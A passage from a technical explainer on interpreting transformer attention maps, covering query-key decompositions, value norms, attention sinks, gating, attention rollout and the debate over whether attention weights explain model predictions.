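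5. Count the components that account for 99% of the sum of the squared singular values. This number is the rank of the property, and the components' directions span the subspaces that encode it in queries and keys.

For example, let each query be (z, t), where z and t are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1. The property of interest is z, so the matching key is (z, t) and the non-matching key is (−z, t). Then C⁺ has 1 and 1 on its diagonal, C⁻ has −1 and 1, and both have zeros elsewhere. Subtracting C⁻ from C⁺ leaves a diagonal of 2 and 0. The contribution from t is the same in both averages, so it cancels, and only the component along the first direction remains.

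Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a task with known answers. They trained a single head on sequences of 16 vectors, each a mixture of two hidden codes, a label and some noise. Another vector contained the codes of one of the 16, and the head had to attend to the matching position and output its label. The method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each code as long as the queries and keys had enough entries for both. Swapping two keys' coordinates in both subspaces moved all the attention from one position to the other. Swapping coordinates in random subspaces of the same size had much less effect.

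The test also exposed two problems. When the queries and keys were too short, the head packed both codes into overlapping directions, and the method no longer recovered the correct ranks. When the queries and keys were long enough, the head often treated each entry of a code as a separate feature, so what the researcher calls one feature may be several in the model.

They then applied the method to the language models Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruit. In Llama, each of five categories took up a single dimension. Swapping the five-dimensional part between two keys moved some, but not all, of the attention from an item in the requested category to an item in another, so these heads must also use something else.

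Another experiment separated two reasons for attending to the same token. The prompts listed nine objects in lettered boxes and asked, for example, which box the jam was in. A head could find the box through the word "jam" or through its place in the list, such as second. Both lead to the same box on a single prompt, as "red" and "first" did in "red, blue". Lee and colleagues isolated the order by keeping the object in the question fixed, shuffling the list, and contrasting the box in the matching place with the others. They isolated the word by contrasting the requested object's box with the box of the object named in an altered question. In the heads they studied, order usually took up 2 or 3 dimensions and the word 9 or 10. Changing only the order part or only the word part of the keys moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it.

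The same subspaces split each score into a part from order, a part from the word and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the word contributed more than the order. The order part also favoured one wrong box while the word part favoured a different wrong one, which would be hard to notice in the attention weights. If the two subspaces overlap, each part's share of the score depends on which part the researcher removes first. The ranks also depend on a convention, because a change of basis that leaves M and every map unchanged can still change the singular values of ΔC.

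The method shows how much of a score it leaves unexplained, which a list of the largest interactions doesn't do by itself. But it can only find properties that someone thought to test.

### Singular vectors of the query-key matrix

Applying a singular value decomposition to M itself requires neither a dictionary nor a choice of property. It gives

M = Σ_k σ_k l_k r_k^T, and therefore s_ij = Σ_k σ_k (l_k · x_i)(r_k · x_j) / √d.

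The singular vectors l_k are at right angles to each other, and so are the r_k. A GPT-2 small head has at most 64 such terms, far fewer than the possible pairs of features. The terms depend only on M, so changes of basis in the queries and keys don't affect them.

In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) used this sum to study GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They looked at cases where a head gave more than half of its attention weight to one token. For each score, they took the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less and set it aside as noise. Typically 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only 2 or 3. They found similarly small numbers on unrelated text.

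The terms matched what was already known about these heads. One head that attends to the previous token mainly used a single term, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, as one would expect if it has to compare whole tokens. When a head gave no token more than half of the weight, its score came from a completely different set of terms. Franco and Crovella observed that large negative terms help determine when a head doesn't attend, although their rule for removing noise discards these terms.

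A small number of large terms doesn't show that the singular vectors are features. Every matrix has singular vectors, and they are always at right angles to each other, while features need not be. To examine when the two coincide, Franco and colleagues trained a small model to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, together with a head that had to attend when one feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. After training, M had one large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors pointed along those two features.

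They also proved a theorem about this situation. Let φ_1 and ψ_1 be the directions of the query-side and key-side features that the head must detect. Let S_Q be the sum of φ_a φ_a^T over all the features that can occur in the query token, and S_K the same sum for the key tokens. If both matrices are invertible, the best M for matching the target attention is proportional to

(S_Q^(−1) φ_1)(S_K^(−1) ψ_1)^T.

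If the features are spread evenly in all directions, S_Q and S_K are multiples of the identity matrix and the singular vectors align exactly with φ_1 and ψ_1. Otherwise, the singular vectors tilt away from those directions. For example, suppose the query token can contain two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707), and the head must detect the first and ignore the second. Then S_Q has rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and the singular vector points along S_Q^(−1) φ_1, which is (1, −1). This is 45 degrees from the first feature and at right angles to the second.

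Franco and colleagues prove that the alignment approximately holds when the spread is close to even. Their bound requires a measure of unevenness to be below 0.5. They measured values between 10 and 55 in GPT-2, using sparse autoencoder features as stand-ins for the true ones, so the bound does not apply to that model. In simulations with similar unevenness, the mean cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees. That is much closer than chance, but a singular vector this far from one feature could also respond to others.

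Alignment also depends on other conditions. In the small model, the features the head needed moved to right angles with the rest during training, which let several pairs align at once. Alignment failed when the features were so rare that the relevant pair hardly ever occurred. When a head had to detect more features than it had dimensions, some of them shared singular vectors. The decomposition is also mathematically ambiguous when two interactions are equally strong, because their singular values are then equal and rotated mixtures of the two original pairs of directions fit just as well.

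In real models, Franco and colleagues could not check the alignment directly, because nobody knows the true features. They instead tested whether a few singular vectors account for most of a head's relative attention, as they should if the alignment holds. In the language model Pythia-160M, on the same kind of prompt as before, 1 to 4 were typically enough by the end of training. When the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random but kept the singular values, a few vectors no longer accounted for most of the relative attention. This rules out the explanation that M just has a few large singular values. The results fit the alignment hypothesis, but they don't show which property of the text a given singular vector represents.

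### Predictions for other inputs

A decomposition predicts what will happen when the input changes, because it identifies the parts of the vectors that the score depends on.

Luger and colleagues tested such a prediction on a cell that the words alone didn't explain. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a" with a weight of 0.87. The largest interaction was between an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a", which an earlier head had written there after attending to the name of a Zambian charity. In other examples, the head had attended between places that didn't belong together. If the mismatch between countries was also the reason here, replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" should reduce the attention. The weight fell to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with its capital, Lusaka. With 51 other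 African countries, the median was 0.27. The higher weight for mismatched countries supports the explanation, but 0.27 is far below 0.87, so something more specific to "Ivory" must have contributed.

They also wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. The pattern was much harder to recognise in ordinary text.

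Predictions from a decomposition can also fail. The model's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from the second token to the first. In the examples they decomposed, a feature for "1" interacted with a feature for the particular three digits that followed, which suggested that the head attends this way for all thousand years. When they tested each year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

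## What a head moves, and why a large weight can matter little

What a head adds to the residual stream depends on the values as well as on the attention weights.

### Weight times transformed value

Multiplying each value by W_O before averaging gives the same result as multiplying the average, so the head's output at position i is

z_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x_j) = W_O W_V x_j.

The output-value matrix, W_O W_V, doesn't change after training, so researchers can also study it without any input. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, picture it as attaching an arrow to every point in the space of residual stream vectors. The head multiplies the arrow at each position it attends to by that position's attention weight, then adds up the results.

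The size of a position's contribution is therefore its weight times the length, or norm, of f(x_j). Suppose the three positions in the worked example have transformed values with norms of 0.1, 5 and 1:

| Position | Attention weight | Norm of f(x_j) | Norm of the contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.140 | 5 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.284 | 1 | 0.28 |

The second position has the smallest weight but contributes about twelve times as much as the first.

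This correction comes from Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and compared the weights with the norms of the weighted vectors. In an average head, the standard deviation of the norm of f(x) was 22% of the mean, so the correction is modest for most pairs of words. But in the most variable head, the norms ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

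The correction made the largest difference for tokens with little meaning of their own. BERT's input contains a separator token after each paragraph, and Clark and colleagues had reported in 2019 that separators, full stops and commas receive very large weights. Kobayashi and colleagues also found large weights for these tokens, but their contributions were generally small because their transformed values tended to be short where their weights were large. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the norm of its transformed value was −0.69 for separators but −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so an ordinary token's weight is almost unrelated to the size of its value.

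They also found that common words had shorter transformed values than rare ones. A word's frequency rank had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the norm of its transformed value, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. A map can therefore show similar weights for "the" and a rare noun even though the head takes much more from the noun. In a German-to-English translation model, matching words with their translations was also more accurate using the norms than using the weights.

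Norms can mislead too, because contributions are vectors and can cancel. The second and third contributions in the table add up to a vector of norm 0.98 if they point in the same direction, but only 0.42 if they point in opposite directions. Adding the same vector to every f(x_j) also changes all the norms, but since the weights sum to 1, the output shifts by that vector wherever the head attends. Later layers may also respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others, so the size of a contribution doesn't determine its effect on the prediction.

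### Attention sinks

BERT's separator tokens are attention sinks, positions that receive much attention but contribute little content. In language models with a causal mask, the sink is usually the first token. Vig and Belinkov observed this in GPT-2 in 2019 and called it "null attention".

The name "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted models to process endless text while storing the keys and values of only the most recent tokens, but the models failed as soon as the first tokens dropped out of storage. With only the latest 1,024 tokens of a long book stored, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1.) Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those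 first four tokens with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so the model needed some tokens at the start of the text, but their content hardly mattered.

They attributed this to the softmax. The weights in a row must sum to 1, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. The first token is a convenient place because every later position can attend to it.

A head can also use a sink to control how much it writes. Suppose the sink has a score of 5 and three other positions have scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. The sink gets a weight of 0.965 and the others get 0.018, 0.011 and 0.007. If f(x_j) is close to zero at the sink, the head writes almost nothing. Without the sink, the other three weights would be 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, about 29 times as large, and the head would write much more. This is probably why the models failed when they lost their first tokens.

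Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, measured how common sinks are. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token's weight, averaged over the rows of a 64-token text, was above 0.3. In the base version of Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink on natural text and 91% had one on random sequences of tokens. Most of the model's heads therefore have a bright first column in their maps even when the input is meaningless.

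A head can get little information about the text by attending to the first token. Because of the causal mask, that token's residual stream vector can't depend on later tokens. Many models start every text with the same special token, so its key and value in each head are the same for every input, apart from any rotation for position. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B the first token's keys and values were much shorter than those of other tokens. The short keys still had high attention scores because they pointed in much the same direction as the queries.

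To find out what causes sinks, Gu and colleagues trained small models with altered attention. In one version, each head had an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to this key in most heads, and the model predicted text just as well. When they gave the extra key a long fixed value vector instead, the sink moved back to the first token, presumably because attending to the key now changed the output. They also replaced the softmax with a function that computes each weight from its own score alone, so the weights no longer had to sum to 1. Fewer than 1% of heads then had a sink. Forcing these weights to sum to 1 brought sinks back in 30% of heads. This is good evidence that requiring the weights to sum to 1 is at least part of the cause.

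### Why models might need sinks

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that attention sinks prevent a model from mixing its tokens too much. Every attention layer averages information from several positions. After many layers, the vectors at different positions can become so similar that the model loses the differences between them.

The argument relies on a bound for how much a small change to the embedding of token i can alter the final vector at position j. If the attention weights stay the same, the effect is at most a constant times a sum over all paths from i to j through the layers. Each path contributes the product of the weights along it, adjusted for the vector that each layer passes on unchanged. Weight that goes to a sink isn't available to the other paths, so a strong sink limits how far a change can spread.

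Barbero and colleagues tested this in Google's Gemma 7B by changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best". The effect of the change spread much further through the model when they removed the special token at the start of the text. But removing the token may also disrupt the model because it was not trained on text without it. In small models whose training text always included such a token, removing it raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

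Their training experiments avoid this problem. The experiments used models of about 120 million parameters, each trained on texts of a different length but with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as the texts got longer, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts more sinks in larger models. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with an average weight above 0.8 on the first token was 46% in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

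One head in Gemma 7B illustrates how a sink works as a default. The head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special first token. The transformed value vector is longest for the apostrophe and shortest for the first token. On a text without apostrophes, this head's map would show only a bright first column, with no sign that the head responds to apostrophes.

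### Registers and gates

Vision transformers have a similar problem. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that some tokens develop unusually long vectors, mostly in uninformative background areas, and that the models use these positions for internal computations. An attention map may therefore highlight a patch of sky for reasons that have little to do with the sky. When Darcet and colleagues trained the models with extra tokens called registers, which belong to no part of the image, the long vectors disappeared from the image patches and the attention maps became smoother.

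Retraining may not be necessary. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) presents a method that finds the neurons responsible for the long vectors and edits their activations while the model runs, to imitate the effect of registers. Comparing models is harder because it requires a cutoff for what counts as an unusually long vector. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) uses the top 2% of tokens in each model. Every model has outliers under this rule, so their presence alone doesn't show that a model has the problem.

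In language models, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, largely removed sinks by giving heads another way to write nothing. They multiply each head's weighted average of values by a gate before applying W_O:

z_i = W_O (g_i ⊙ Σ_j α_ij W_V x_j), where g_i = sigmoid(W_G x_i).

W_G is another learned matrix, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the sigmoid keeps every entry of g_i between 0 and 1. If the entries are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing at position i, wherever it attends.

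Qiu and colleagues compared several kinds of gate in models with 15 billion parameters:

| Gate | Average attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate for each head, computed at the query position | 4.8% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Applied to the values before averaging | 29.7% |
| The same for every input | 36.4% |
| Unable to fall below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The sink nearly vanished only when a gate let the model close each head separately for each query. The model with this gate also predicted text better than the one without it (perplexity 5.76 versus 6.03). A gate that could not fall below 0.5 left the sink almost unchanged, which suggests that the ability to shut a head off is what removes the sink.

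Maps from gated models are easier to read because they lack the bright column, but a large weight can still matter little. The average gate value in the most successful version was 0.116, so the gate often removes most of what a head has collected, and the map doesn't show the gate values.

Two models trained on the same text can therefore have very different maps because one has a gate or registers and the other doesn't. The most striking feature of a map may reflect the architecture more than the input. A common remedy is to leave out the sink and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, but this hides how little the head is doing. In the example with a score of 5, rescaling would turn a weight of 0.018 into 0.506, so a nearly inactive head would seem to attend strongly to one word.

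### Different weights with the same output

Even when a head's output is large, it may not depend on the particular weights in the head's map. Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) that when the input is long enough, many different sets of weights give exactly the same output.

Different attention weights can produce the same output, as an example with three tokens shows. Suppose the tokens' values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, with the usual weights of 0.576, 0.140 and 0.284. The weighted average is 1.708. Subtracting 0.28 from the first and third weights and adding 0.56 to the second gives 0.296, 0.700 and 0.004. These weights are also positive, sum to 1 and give an average of 1.708. The largest weight has moved from the first token to the second, but every later part of the model receives the same input as before.

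The general argument has the same steps. Let α be a row of weights over n tokens, and let T be the matrix whose rows are the vectors f(x_j), so that the head's output is αT. Adding a row of changes δ to α leaves the output the same if δT = 0. These δ form the left null space of T. All the vectors f(x_j) have passed through a value with only d_v entries, so T has rank at most d_v, and the condition δT = 0 imposes at most d_v independent equations on the n entries of δ. Requiring the entries of δ to sum to 0, so that the new weights still sum to 1, adds one more. This leaves at least

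n − d_v − 1

independent directions in which the weights can change. Since softmax weights are always positive, a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them positive. In a head with values of 64 entries, a row of 100 weights has at least 35 such directions.

This doesn't mean that the map is wrong or that the head could have computed every alternative. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the condition that the queries and keys must be able to produce the alternative weights. Queries and keys have few entries, which rules out many altered maps of long texts. The alternatives also stop being equivalent when the values change. If the second value in the example rises from 2 to 5 and the weights stay the same, the original weights give 2.128 and the alternative weights give 3.808. The weights therefore affect how the head would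 respond to a different value, even though they can't be determined from the output on this input.

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of α that lies in the null space and called the remainder effective attention. In the example, it is 0.122, 0.244 and 0.366. These numbers still give 1.708, but they no longer sum to 1, and in other cases some can be negative. The third token has the largest number, although its original weight was only 0.284. When each value has a single entry, effective attention is always proportional to the values, so it reflects the values as much as the attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different projection whose results still form a probability distribution.

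In BERT, whose value vectors have 64 entries, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention on texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the two became less similar as texts got longer. The peak of attention to separator tokens in the middle layers disappeared almost completely in effective attention. This agrees with the small norms that Kobayashi and colleagues found for the same tokens by a different method.

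### The word on the axis

Above the first layer, the vector at the position of "bank" can hold information from other words, such as "river". Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of the original token is left in such vectors. They measured how sensitive each vector in BERT was to small changes in each input token, then converted these sensitivities into shares that sum to 100%.

After the first layer, the token at the vector's own position had a median share of 30.6%. The median fell to 14.4% by layer 6 and 10.7% by layer 12. In the first three layers, a position's own token always had the largest share, but in the last two, another token had a larger share at 30% of positions.

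However, the label isn't arbitrary. Brunner and colleagues also trained a linear map to recover the input token from the vector at its position, choosing among the tokens of the same sentence. In the last layer, the map identified 93% of tokens correctly. So a vector can identify its token even when it depends more on the rest of the sentence. A head's output-value matrix determines which part of the vector the head passes on.

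### Attention rollout

If the vector at "bank" contains information from "river", one can try to trace that information back through the earlier maps. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout for this purpose. Let W_l be the attention map of layer l, averaged over its heads. Each layer adds its result to the existing vector, so rollout gives half of the weight to the position itself:

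A_l = 0.5 W_l + 0.5 I,

where I is the identity matrix. The rollout after layer l is then the matrix product

R_l = A_l A_(l−1) … A_1.

Each entry of R_l is the sum, over all paths from an input token to a position in layer l, of the product of the weights along each path.

Suppose two successive layers both have the three-token map from the worked example. Averaging that map with the identity matrix changes its third row from 0.576, 0.140 and 0.284 to 0.288, 0.070 and 0.642. Multiplying the two resulting matrices gives a third row of 0.480, 0.108 and 0.412. The first token's weight rises from 0.288 to 0.480 because the third position attends to it in both layers and the second position also attends to it.

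Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer transformer without a causal mask that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the predicted probability of the correct answer. The rank correlation between these changes and the last layer's attention was 0.29 for the ordinary weights and 0.71 for rollout. Attention flow, a related method that treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each token, gave 0.70. The improvement was much smaller in a larger model that classifies the sentiment of sentences. Correlations with the output's sensitivity to each token were 0.09 for ordinary attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow in that model.

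Rollout corrects the labels on the axes, but it still leaves out the values. It treats every weight as the share of information that moves, so it counts attention to a sink as a large transfer even when f(x_j) is close to zero. All its numbers are positive, so it can't represent contributions that cancel. It also averages the heads, which hides differences between them, and omits the feed-forward parts of the layers. The factor of 0.5 is a convention. If a layer adds a vector of norm 1 to a vector of norm 10, giving half of the weight to attention greatly overstates the change. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "information flow" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for how the model's vectors change.

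Another problem is that a causal mask biases rollout towards early tokens. The first position can only attend to itself, so anything rollout assigns to it stays there. If twelve layers all had the map from the example, rollout would assign about 92% of the third position's information to the first token, even without a sink. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and recommended correcting for the number of positions each token can attend to. *AtMan* (2023) applies rollout to a model that generates text from images and reports large artefacts elsewhere, at the last two image patches. It suggests the causal mask as a possible cause.

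Rollout also does not depend on which output is being explained. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that, in image classifiers, rollout estimates how much each patch contributes to the vector used for classification, regardless of which class gets the highest score. A patch that counts for "cat" can therefore have the same rollout value as one that counts against it.

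## Whether a map explains the prediction on the same input

People often present an attention map as an explanation of a model's output, for example by saying that a classifier called a film review negative because it attended to the word "waste". If a map doesn't explain the prediction on its own input, it can't support a general claim about what drives the model's outputs.

### What "explain" can mean

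An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a reader, and faithful if it describes how the model reached its output. Attention to "waste" in a negative review is a plausible explanation regardless of how the model uses the word, but it is faithful only if the vector at that position affects the output in the way the explanation implies.

Researchers usually test faithfulness by changing something and observing the output. A set of words is necessary for a prediction if removing it changes the prediction. It is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when only those words remain. Suppose a classifier calls a review negative whenever it contains "terrible" or "awful", and a review contains both. Each word is sufficient, but neither is necessary. Deleting either word alone doesn't change the prediction, even though the classifier responds to both.

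*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance. An explanation's importance scores must predict the effects of those interventions within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered states they produce. Without that training, an effect may only show that the model behaves oddly in unfamiliar states.

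### Attention and other measures of importance

The dispute over whether attention explains predictions began in 2019 with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and carry information from one word to the next. Each word's vector, called a hidden state, therefore depends on the surrounding words. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied models that read the text in both directions, average the hidden states using a single row of attention weights and compute the output from that average. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diabetes from hospital records and answering questions about news articles.

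Jain and Wallace argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. One measure they used was the gradient, which gives how much a very small change to a word changes the output when the attention weights are held fixed. The other was leave-one-out, which gives how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They compared the attention ranking of the words with the ranking from each measure using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of words, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs and −1 if they agree on none.

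For IMDb film reviews, the mean correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on about 68% of pairs. For messages about baseball or hockey, it was only 0.08 in one class and 0.13 in the other. In a simpler model, where each hidden state depends on only one word, the correlation was about 0.65 on both tasks. A likely cause of the poor agreement is therefore that hidden states combine information from several words. The weight shown over "waste" applies to a vector that may hold information from the whole review, as the vector for "bank" may in the higher layers of a transformer.

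Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either. Jain and Wallace warned that neither measure is the ground truth, and that many irrelevant words can lower a rank correlation.

They also argued that different attention weights should lead to different predictions. If they don't, a map with other weights would explain the output equally well. To test this, they kept the hidden states fixed and replaced the weights. For one negative review, the model gave a 0.01 probability of a positive verdict, with much of the attention on "waste". Shuffling the weights at random changed this probability by a median of 0.006. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while preserving the output, and found a map that emphasised "was" and again gave a probability of 0.01.

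Such alternatives existed for many inputs on every task. The main exception was the hospital records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic. A few words indicate diabetes very reliably, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

### Removing the largest weights

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) tests whether attention ranks the vectors that enter the attention layer by their importance for the decision. This is a lower standard than identifying the important words in the input. Serrano and Smith set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and recomputed the output. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero, putting the model in a state that never occurred in training.

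The three-token example shows how attention weights can fail this test. With values of 1, 2 and 3 and weights of 0.576, 0.140 and 0.284, the weighted average is 1.708. Suppose the model answers "yes" if the average is above 1.5. Removing the first token, which has the largest weight, raises the average to 2.670, so the answer is still "yes". Removing the third token instead lowers the average to 1.196 and changes the answer, although that token has only about half the weight of the first.

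Serrano and Smith tested models that sort questions by topic or predict review ratings. Some models had one attention layer over all the words. Others had one over the words of each sentence and another over the sentences, and in these they altered only the sentence weights. Removing the sentence with the largest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84.2% to 89.6% of cases, depending on the data, neither removal changed the decision. In another 7.6% to 12.2%, removing the top sentence changed the decision and removing the random one did not. They suggest that several sentences often contain enough evidence for the same answer, in which case each can be sufficient without being necessary.

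They then removed items one at a time, starting with the largest weight, until the decision flipped. A good ranking should flip the decision after few removals. They also ranked the items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In the three-token example, this gradient is the token's value, so the third token comes first. In every model whose vectors mixed information from several words, the gradient ranking flipped the decision with fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did.

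Recurrent models with attention over all the words often kept their decision until most of the weights were removed. Models that mixed only neighbouring words changed their decisions sooner, and models without any mixing changed theirs soonest. In the models without mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. This supports the explanation from Jain and Wallace's simple model that attention weights are more informative when each vector still represents a single word.

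### Rival maps and trained weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but rejected their conclusion from altering the attention weights. They objected that the part of the model that computes these weights learns its parameters together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had edited the weights directly, separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce the edited weights.

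They also denied that an explanation has to be the only one. An average IMDb review has 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to one number. That number depends on the attention weights only through a weighted sum, so it behaves like the output of a head whose values have a single entry. By the earlier count, the weights can change in 179 − 1 − 1 = 177 independent directions without changing that number. Finding alternative weights is even easier when the model is confident. Jain and Wallace allowed the probability to move by 0.01, so for a prediction of 0.01, any weights that gave a probability below 0.02 would pass, even if they greatly changed the evidence behind the prediction.

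Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on similar recurrent classifiers. They first checked whether the models needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On the baseball and hockey messages, this reduced the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier, only from 0.942 to 0.934. On a set of news articles, it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. They therefore excluded both tasks. The messages had also given Jain and Wallace's weakest correlations, so part of the original result came from a task where attention contributed little. On the diabetes task, the score fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706.

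In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random starting points to measure how much attention varies between ordinary training runs. The models' attention maps were similar on short film reviews but varied a great deal on the records of patients without diabetes. This variation makes the very different maps that Jain and Wallace found for such records less surprising.

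They then trained a whole model to match the original's predictions while making its attention as different as possible. Because one set of parameters had to produce the weights for every text, this was harder than editing each map. It still succeeded to a considerable degree. On all four remaining tasks, the new model could match the original's F1 score with a mean Jensen-Shannon divergence of at least 0.405 between the two models' weights. (This measure of the difference between two distributions ranges from 0 to about 0.693.)

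In the last test, they used attention weights to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. They froze the weights from a recurrent model and trained the simple network around them. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
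| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Model trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights therefore pick out words that are informative about the right answer. This is evidence against the view that attention weights are arbitrary, but it doesn't establish how the recurrent model used them. The weights of the model trained to attend differently may be just as faithful to that model. If its hidden state at "was" contains information from "waste", the model gets that information by attending to "was". The same weight doesn't help a network that sees only the word "was", because that network has no information from "waste" at that position.

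Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether a map explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation a reader wants. Several maps can each be a plausible account of one prediction. Their own results give reason to doubt that attention provides a single faithful account. The objection about edited weights also applies to Serrano and Smith, who changed the weights by hand. However, their conclusion depends only on the finding that removing highly weighted vectors often has little effect, so the altered weights don't have to count as a rival explanation.

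### Shifting attention in language models

The numbers from 2019 don't carry over to transformers. In these recurrent classifiers, a single row of weights leads directly to the output. A transformer has many heads, and its residual stream also carries each vector past every attention layer, so changing one map will often matter less. But a change in an early layer alters the queries and keys of later layers. A language model also outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which is harder to keep unchanged than a yes-or-no answer.

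Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, changed attention in four language models while they ran. The researchers suspected that articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they call function tokens, help to relay information across a sentence. If attention to these tokens matters for this, more of it should help. They added a constant δ to every attention score for a function token, in all heads and layers:

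s'_ij = s_ij + δ if token j is a function token, and s'_ij = s_ij otherwise.

They tried values of δ up to 2. At δ = 2, the average weight on function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B, a model from Meta, and by 24% in Llama-3.2-1B. Dangal and Shakya report the effect as a change in "degradation", in percentage points, at various distances:

| Model | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
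| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse by up to 5.03 points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better by up to 2.82 points at short distances, worse by up to 1.53 at long ones, about zero overall |

They conclude that average attention is "largely descriptive rather than prescriptive", and that function tokens matter because of the information in their vectors. In support, they found that inserting commas at likely clause boundaries harmed predictions less than inserting random words. This comparison is imperfect because they also put the random words in random places.

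The evidence for their conclusion is weaker than it first appears. The paper's only formula for degradation is the percentage by which attention at a given distance falls below attention at five tokens. If the table reports this percentage, the experiment measured a change in attention, not in the model's predictions. The shift in attention was also small for such a large δ. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so a head that gave function tokens 30% of its weight would then give them 76%. Dangal and Shakya verified the shift only at a distance of five tokens. They also applied the same δ to every head, so helpful and harmful changes could cancel out.

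Dangal and Shakya also tested whether attention predicts how well a model retrieves facts. Each prompt contained four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. With the relevant fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and Llama-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya treat this as evidence against attention as a predictor, but the better model also retained more attention over distance. Attention fell by 82% in OPT-1.3B and by 90% in Llama-3.2-1B. Their view has better support from another result, which is that both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, even though attention was much higher at 10. However, the spacing between the facts also changed.

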